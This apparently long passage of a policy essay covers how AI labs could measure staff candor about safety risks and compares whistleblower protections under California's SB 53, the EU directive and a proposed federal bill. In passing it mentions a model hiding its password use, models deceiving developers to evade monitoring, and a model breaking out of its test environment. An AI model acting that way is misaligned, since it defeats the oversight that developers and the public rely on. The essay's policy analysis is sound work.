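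Response times measure how the organization treats the concerns it hears. The lab could record how long each report waits before a qualified person examines it, and what share of reports get an answer before the decision they concern. An average can hide a long delay on an urgent report. If nine reports wait one day and the tenth waits 31, the average is four days, but the tenth may have been about a launch planned for the week it was filed.

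The most direct test is to plant a problem. The lab could secretly add a realistic fake record to Lena's test results, showing a model hiding its use of a password. It could then see whether she notices and reports it, and what the executive eventually hears. Many companies already send their staff fake phishing emails for a similar reason.

Planted problems can damage trust if the lab uses them to catch individuals. The lab should tell staff in advance that some records will be fake, publish only combined results, and remove the fakes before anyone makes a real launch decision. It should also ask people afterward whether they saw the problem, because a tester who never opened the record should not be counted as staying silent.

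### When reports rise from 10 to 30

If a lab receives 10 safety reports one year and 30 the next, the lab may have become more dangerous, or its staff may have become more willing to report problems. Executives can't tell which from the number of reports alone.

In a hypothetical first year, the lab had 60 hazards, of which staff noticed 40 and reported 10. One in five of the unreported hazards led to an incident, and none of the reported ones did. The table compares two possible second years, one in which the number of hazards tripled and one in which staff became three times as likely to report the hazards they noticed.

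| | First year | Second year, three times the hazards | Second year, three times the candor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Planted problems reported, out of 20 that staff noticed | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Hazards found by auditing a random tenth of the work | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| Incidents | 10 | 30 | 6 |
| Incidents someone foresaw but did not report | 6 (60%) | 18 (60%) | 2 (33%) |

Because the lab knows how many problems were planted, it can roughly estimate how many real hazards staff noticed by dividing the number of real hazards they reported by the share of planted problems they reported. In the first year, staff reported 10 real hazards and 25% of the planted problems, which gives an estimate of 40. The second year's 30 reports would give an estimate of 120 if the share were still 25%, meaning there were more hazards, or 40 if it had risen to 75%, meaning there was more candor.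 If staff reported nine of the 20 planted problems in the second year, the estimate would be about 67, meaning that hazards and candor had both increased.

The lab will overestimate how candid its staff are if the planted problems are easier to report than real ones, perhaps because they embarrass nobody's manager. Small numbers also limit what the lab can learn. A rise from five planted problems reported to 15 is unlikely to be chance, but the difference between six foreseen incidents out of ten and two out of six could easily be.

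Someone should also read the reports, because 30 reports might describe ten hazards three times each, or include 20 complaints unrelated to safety. The lab should work out the number of hazards per test too, because if it tested three times as many models in the second year, hazards could triple without any single model becoming more dangerous.

### What labs publish, and a trial they could run

Labs have published little of this kind of information, though Google is a partial exception. Fernández Castro mentions its Project Aristotle, which identified psychological safety as key to a team's success, but that research studied team performance, not whether staff report dangerous models. The Future of Life Institute's very low scores for quality control suggest that labs disclose almost nothing about how well their reporting channels work, though they may run good surveys privately.

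A lab with 100 teams could run a useful trial in six months. It would pair teams that do similar work and choose one from each pair at random. Managers of the chosen teams would ask each person a specific question about risk every two weeks, tell their team about a criticism they themselves had received, answer every concern within two working days, and report each month what they had done. The other managers would start doing the same six months later.

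The lab should not rely on a survey score alone. Judging by the Sandoz results, a trial with 50 teams in each group would reliably detect only gains in psychological safety of about four points or more, which is over twice the gain from the guide about needs. Several labs could pool their results to detect smaller gains.

With planted problems, the trial could detect a change in behavior using fewer teams. If each team noticed two during the trial and teams in the control group reported 25% of them, the trial would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 45%. This assumes that about a fifth of the variation in reporting is between teams. The lab should also compare response times, count the hours investigators spend on false alarms, and repeat the survey a year later. Serious incidents would be too rare to compare.

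Outside researchers should hold the individual survey answers, and the lab should commit beforehand to publishing the results. If survey scores rise but staff report no more of the planted problems, managers have made people more comfortable without getting more information from them. If staff report more but the lab takes longer to respond, it needs more investigators before it encourages anyone else to speak up.

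Such a trial would reveal little about the most senior leaders, because they oversee teams in both groups. *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* (Detert and Treviño, 2010) found that leaders above an employee's direct supervisor also influence whether she thinks she can speak up. Detert and Treviño propose that the leaders who matter most are those with the power to resolve the main uncertainties in her work. For Lena, that might be the vice president who shortened her manager's report to "no blocking issues". A lab with several vice presidents could have them adopt the new habits one at a time, in random order, and check whether reporting improves in each department after its vice president starts. The lab couldn't run the same comparison for its chief executive, who may matter most, because it has only one.

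## Legal protection for employees who report AI risks

If a chief executive reacts badly to a warning, nobody else in the company can do much to protect the person who gave it, but a court might. Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish people for reporting certain things to certain recipients. An employee who reports something else, or reports to someone else, may get no protection.

### Why a danger is harder to report than a crime

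American whistleblower law has grown one industry at a time, usually after a disaster. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the fraud at the energy company Enron, and the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis. Sayidali and colleagues explain that federal law generally protects private-sector workers only if they report a particular kind of wrongdoing. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only by government employees. Most state laws, though not New York's, protect only reports of illegal acts.

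An accountant who finds forged invoices can point to the invoices and to the law against forging them, but Lena has only three odd records and a belief about what the model might do later. Sayidali and colleagues give a real example, in which a model broke out of its test environment and reached Hugging Face's servers. If an OpenAI employee had warned the government beforehand that a model might break out, it is unclear whether any law would have protected that person.

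Legislators can close this gap by protecting reports of danger whether or not anyone has broken a law. They can also require companies to control the danger, so that ignoring it becomes illegal and older protections for reporting lawbreaking apply. California has done some of both, the European Union relies mainly on legal duties, and a bill in the US Congress would protect reports of danger directly.

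### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, gives its strongest protection to a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a death caused by losing control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

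A covered employee can report a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases where the model also gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

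The employee can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, her boss, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate. Luskin (2025) points out in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR, so Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, could not rely on this part of the act for his conversations with METR.

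Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. The company must send the person who reported a monthly update on its investigation and response. It must share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any officer or director whom the report accuses. An employee can use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause" for that belief. Someone with a sincere but poorly founded fear can therefore use the channel and still lack this protection if her manager guesses who she is.

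Employees who are not responsible for these risks have to rely on section 1102.5 of California's labor code, an older law that protects anyone who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. SB 53 made that section more useful by requiring large developers to follow their own safety frameworks and prohibiting all frontier developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An engineer who learns that his lab skipped a test can now report it as a violation, but only if the lab's framework required the test.

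SB 53 offers a dismissed employee more help in the first weeks than at the end of a lawsuit. A covered employee can ask a court for a temporary order against the company by showing reasonable cause to believe that it retaliated. The court must consider whether refusing the order would frighten her colleagues, and the order stays in force during an appeal. If she wins, the court can award her attorney's fees. But the act's whistleblower provisions don't mention back pay or damages, so she would have to seek those under other laws. The fines of up to $1 million for violating a framework don't cover retaliation.

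### The European directive and its reporting tool

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. Since August 2, 2026, it has also covered people who report breaches of the AI Act. According to Kodama and Chen, the protection applies to people whose contracts come under EU law, so it is more useful to a researcher in Paris than to one in San Francisco.

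The directive protects far more kinds of worker than SB 53 does, including self-employed contractors, subcontractors' staff, trainees, job applicants and former employees. They need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true, and they can go straight to the authorities without telling the company first. They can go public if the authorities fail to act in time, normally within three months, or if the public faces an imminent or obvious danger.

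A report must still concern a breach, but the directive also counts conduct that defeats a rule's purpose without literally violating it. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. A lab that knows about a grave hazard and does nothing is therefore probably breaking the law in Europe, even if doing nothing would be legal in most of the United States.

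The European AI Office, which supervises these developers, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. It lets people send documents anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, but not Meta, have also signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which commits them not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that the person reasonably believes to be true. The promise applies even without a breach, and it covers anyone who learned the information through work for the company. But the companies made it to regulators, so an employee might find it hard to enforce on her own.

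### The proposed federal law

Republican senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025 (U.S. Senate, 2025). One of them, Democrat Chris Coons, said that AI companies' restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage disclosures to the government (Office of Sen. Chris Coons, 2025).

The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide. They could report any violation of federal law connected with AI, a security weakness that might let someone steal an advanced system, or a failure "to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths for such a danger. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, a supervisor,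 or a colleague with the authority to act.

An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not decided the case within 180 days, she could take it to a jury in federal court. If she won, she would get her job back with her seniority intact, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that covers her legal costs. Her employer could not use a contract to make her give up these rights or take the dispute to private arbitration.

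Congress had not passed the bill by late August 2026. In June, Grassley and Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the best chance of getting the protections to a vote.

### Three people report the same hazard

Suppose tests suggest that a lab's new model, acting alone, could shut down the computer systems of several hospitals at once. The lab's framework sets no limit for this. The lab has run every test it promised and described the results honestly, and its executives have decided to launch the model. A pretraining engineer, a contractor who tests the model, and Lena each think that patients could die. The table shows how they would fare in California, under EU law if it covered their contracts, and under the federal bill if Congress passed it.

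| | SB 53 | EU directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena, a safety evaluator | Protected if the danger reaches the catastrophic threshold | Protected if she reasonably believes the lab is breaching the AI Act | Protected if she reasonably believes the lab has failed to respond appropriately |
| Pretraining engineer | Probably not protected | Same as Lena | Same as Lena |
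| Contractor | Not protected | Same as Lena | Protected if the lab pays her directly, less clear if an agency does |
| Whom they can tell | Attorney general, federal authorities, a boss, or a covered colleague who can investigate | The company, national authorities or the AI Office, and sometimes the public | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or someone at the company who can act |
| What they could recover | A quick court order and legal fees, with damages uncertain | Compensation and interim relief under national law | The job back, double back pay, damages and legal costs |

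California's SB 53 protects Lena if she can reasonably say that more than 50 patients might die or suffer serious injury in one attack. It does not protect her if she expects 20 deaths and less than $1 billion in damage, although 20 deaths would easily count as a substantial danger under the federal bill.

The pretraining engineer may have noticed the problem before Lena did, but assessing such risks is not his job and the lab has broken no law. He could tell Lena, who could then report it under the act, but the act wouldn't clearly protect him for telling her. Luskin thinks he might still have a claim under an older doctrine from California's courts, which forbids firing people for reasons that violate public policy.

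Contractors are in the weakest position in California, because SB 53 protects only employees. In September 2026 the state created a system for certifying independent AI evaluators, so more people outside the labs may soon see evidence of danger. The federal bill would cover independent contractors, but it defines an employer as someone who pays the worker. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that researchers at outside evaluation organizations would have no protection against the lab whose model they test. They propose covering anyone whom a developer has given access to a private system under a written agreement.

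In Europe, all three would have a good case if the lab ignored the hazard. If the lab had added safeguards that experts consider adequate, their case would be harder to make, because they would need reasonable grounds to think the safeguards fell short of what the AI Act requires.

### Did late amendments hollow out SB 53?

California's Assembly amended SB 53 on September 5, 2025, according to a California Legislature analysis, and the governor signed it 24 days later. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. Luskin criticizes the final version for leaving out contractors, consultants, outside auditors and most of a lab's own staff, and she considers the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion arbitrary and hard to prove. Dodd-Frank, by comparison,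 doesn't require a fraud to reach a minimum size before protecting the person who reports it.

There is a reasonable case for the narrow version. People who assess risk for a living see more of the evidence and should raise fewer false alarms. A high threshold also keeps the attorney general's office, which has few AI experts, from judging every technical dispute at a lab. Employees' reports might also contain information that could endanger the public, which is why the legislature exempted them from public records requests.

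SB 53 also faced political obstacles. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter AI safety bill in 2024. A California State Assembly analysis lists Anthropic among SB 53's supporters, but two industry groups opposed the bill and three others opposed it unless amended. The September amendments also required large developers to publish safety frameworks, which gave ordinary employees more violations to report.

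These arguments support the limits on what employees can report, and to whom, more strongly than the limit on which employees are protected. If a pretraining engineer has to show reasonable cause and can report only to the attorney general or someone inside the company, protecting him creates little risk of a leak. He may also be the only person who saw what happened during training.

Narrow definitions can leave whistleblowers unprotected. Gitau and colleagues recount that Senators Grassley and Patrick Leahy, who had written Sarbanes-Oxley's whistleblower section, later complained that the Department of Labor was reading it too narrowly. The department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many of them because the employee worked for a subsidiary instead of the parent company. Congress changed the law to cover subsidiaries in 2010. An AI lab's lawyers could similarly argue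 that an engineer who mentioned a risk was never "responsible" for assessing it.

California's attorney general must publish a summary of covered employees' reports every year, starting in January 2027. A low number of reports might not be reassuring, just as it might not be inside a lab. One reason in this case is that the definition of a covered employee may exclude most of the people who have seen a danger.

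### Federal attempts to override state law

Federal law can override SB 53, and its opponents have tried several ways to block it. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The privacy group EPIC has contested each federal move since then and argues that neither a president nor an agency can cancel a state's law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

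Some members of Congress want to override some state AI laws. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. In *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum expects this to affect SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois the most. The draft has its own ban on retaliation, but the ban covers only reports of violations of federal AI law. The draft does not require companies to provide an anonymous reporting channel or tell employees their rights.

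In July the two sponsors turned part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would set a single national standard for transparency, audits and reporting on catastrophic risk. The announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), lists audits and incident reports among the bill's requirements but does not mention whistleblowers. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows the bill awaiting action in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

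Binding federal AI rules of any kind have progressed slowly. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September 2026, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The heads of several AI companies instead signed a voluntary accord with Trump, promising internal controls and outside auditors.

An override could weaken employees' protection even if it left SB 53's ban on retaliation in place. If Congress cancelled a lab's duty under California law to follow its framework, breaking the framework might no longer be illegal, and the pretraining engineer would then lose the one thing he can safely report. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would only partly replace that protection, because it covers dangers and violations of federal law but not violations of state law. Gitau and colleagues want the Act to cover state violations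 too.

### Proving why someone lost her job

SB 53 and the federal bill both make retaliation easier to prove than in an ordinary lawsuit. Under SB 53, the employee has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the company's decision. The company then has to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have made the same decision for legitimate reasons without the report. The federal bill uses a similar rule taken from aviation law.

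Suppose a lab fires Lena for discussing test results on a private messaging app, and a judge concludes that her safety report contributed to the decision. The judge also thinks there is a 60% chance that the lab would have fired her for the messages alone. If Lena had to prove that she would have kept her job if she hadn't made the report, she would lose. Under SB 53 she should win, because the lab must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway, and a 60% chance is well short of that.

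An employee still has to show that her report contributed to the employer's decision to punish her, and the company holds most of the evidence. Under the EU directive, she only has to show that she made a report and then suffered harm. The court then presumes retaliation unless the employer can justify what it did. Some of California's other labor laws presume retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, and Gitau and colleagues want the same rule in the federal bill.

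A 90-day presumption of retaliation would always cover safety staff who report often enough. If Lena makes a protected report every two months as part of her job, any dismissal would fall within 90 days of a report, and the lab would have to justify it. That seems reasonable to ask of a company with good records. But the presumption would apply whether or not anyone minded her reports, so it would not indicate the company's motives.

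All these rules work best for a dismissal, which has a date and usually a stated reason. They are less help to someone whose coworkers stop inviting her to meetings, the kind of penalty that many of Milliken and colleagues' interviewees feared most. Lena could win her job back in court and still find that her coworkers don't trust her.

Winning may not fully compensate Lena either. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. Courts have not settled whether back pay includes unvested equity. Suppose Lena earns that much, is out of work for a year, and then takes a job with the same salary but no equity, so that she loses two more years of unvested equity. Her total loss is about $1.1 million. Double back pay would cover all of it if equity were included, but only about $557,000, or half,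 if back pay were limited to salary.

Many lab employees are also in the United States on visas that depend on their employer. If fired, they could lose the right to live in the country long before a court decides their case. The federal bill does not address this, and it has no equivalent of SB 53's quick court order.

### Evidence from fraud and workplace safety

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of them, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%). Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

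Legal protection seemed to make little difference. The share of frauds exposed by employees did not rise after Sarbanes-Oxley banned retaliation in 2002, though the study covered only a short period after the change. Financial rewards seemed to matter more. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government can collect part of the money it recovers, and this happens most often in healthcare. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% of those in other industries. The gap may have other causes, as healthcare fraud could be easier for staff to see. The study also covers only frauds that somebody discovered.

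Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos tested the effect of fear more directly in *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021). American states raise their unemployment benefits at different times and for reasons unrelated to any one company's conduct. When benefits rose, employees sent more complaints about unsafe workplaces to the federal safety regulator, because losing a job had become less costly.

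With Aiyesha Dey, the same researchers studied financial rewards in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), using court decisions that changed how much whistleblowers could expect to gain under the False Claims Act. Stronger incentives led to more lawsuits. The government also investigated the cases for longer and joined or settled a larger share of them, so the extra lawsuits were apparently not just attempts to make easy money.

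*Whistleblower Protection* (2020), by Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider, reports a laboratory experiment in which participants played employers, employees and prosecutors. Protecting anyone who claimed to believe that something was wrong produced more honest reports, but also more false ones from employees who wanted to keep their jobs. The false reports gave prosecutors less reason to investigate, which weakened the deterrent to wrongdoing. Requiring some factual support reduced the problem. This favors the "reasonable belief" standard over protecting everyone who claims to be sincere.

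### When the report is a forecast

The finding most likely to hold at an AI lab is that people report more when they have less to lose. Higher unemployment benefits would hardly matter to someone earning $557,000, but protecting her equity could encourage her to report. In the earlier example, Lena needed the chance of a fix to be above 70%, mostly because she stood to lose her equity. If the law gave her an even chance of recovering it, she would need the chance of a fix to be only above 40%.

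Whistleblower rewards are harder to adapt to AI risks. The government can pay a fraud whistleblower out of the money it recovers, but preventing a catastrophe doesn't recover any money. Even if California gave Lena 30% of the largest fine for a violation of SB 53, she would receive $300,000, about what a typical Anthropic engineer gets in equity in a year. And if the state paid for warnings instead of proven violations, employees would have a reason to exaggerate every risk.

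None of these laws require employees to be right, but judges will have to decide what counts as a reasonable belief when experts disagree. This will be harder than in a case about a false invoice, which a court can usually verify, because a court can't wait to see whether a model kills anyone. SB 53 requires the risk to be "material" but doesn't give a probability. If Lena puts the chance of a deadly attack at 3% and her lab's executives put it at 0.1%, both might have good arguments, and no court has yet decided how high the probability must be.

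Gitau and colleagues rightly want Congress to delete the words about failing "to appropriately respond" from the federal bill, because a company could point to almost any response and argue that the employee was never entitled to protection. If the lab in the hospital example had held two meetings about the hazard before launching, Lena would have to persuade a court that the meetings were not enough, which is close to asking it to decide whether the launch was safe. Deleting the phrase would put very little burden on a responsible lab, which would only have to avoid punishing someone for mentioning a danger it was already dealing with.

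The word "specific" also leaves out some of the most important doubts, because it makes these laws protect people who find a fault in a plan better than people who question its goal. Lena's warning about hospitals names a model, an ability and a likely kind of victim. But a researcher who thinks the whole race toward superintelligence is reckless, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic, would struggle to describe a specific danger in the legal sense.

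Even a protected report may reach someone who can't do much about it. California's attorney general can seek fines if a lab breaks its framework and can forward a report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but SB 53 gives the office no power to stop the launch of a dangerous model that complies with the law. The European Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market, so a report to its AI Office has a better chance of changing what the lab does.
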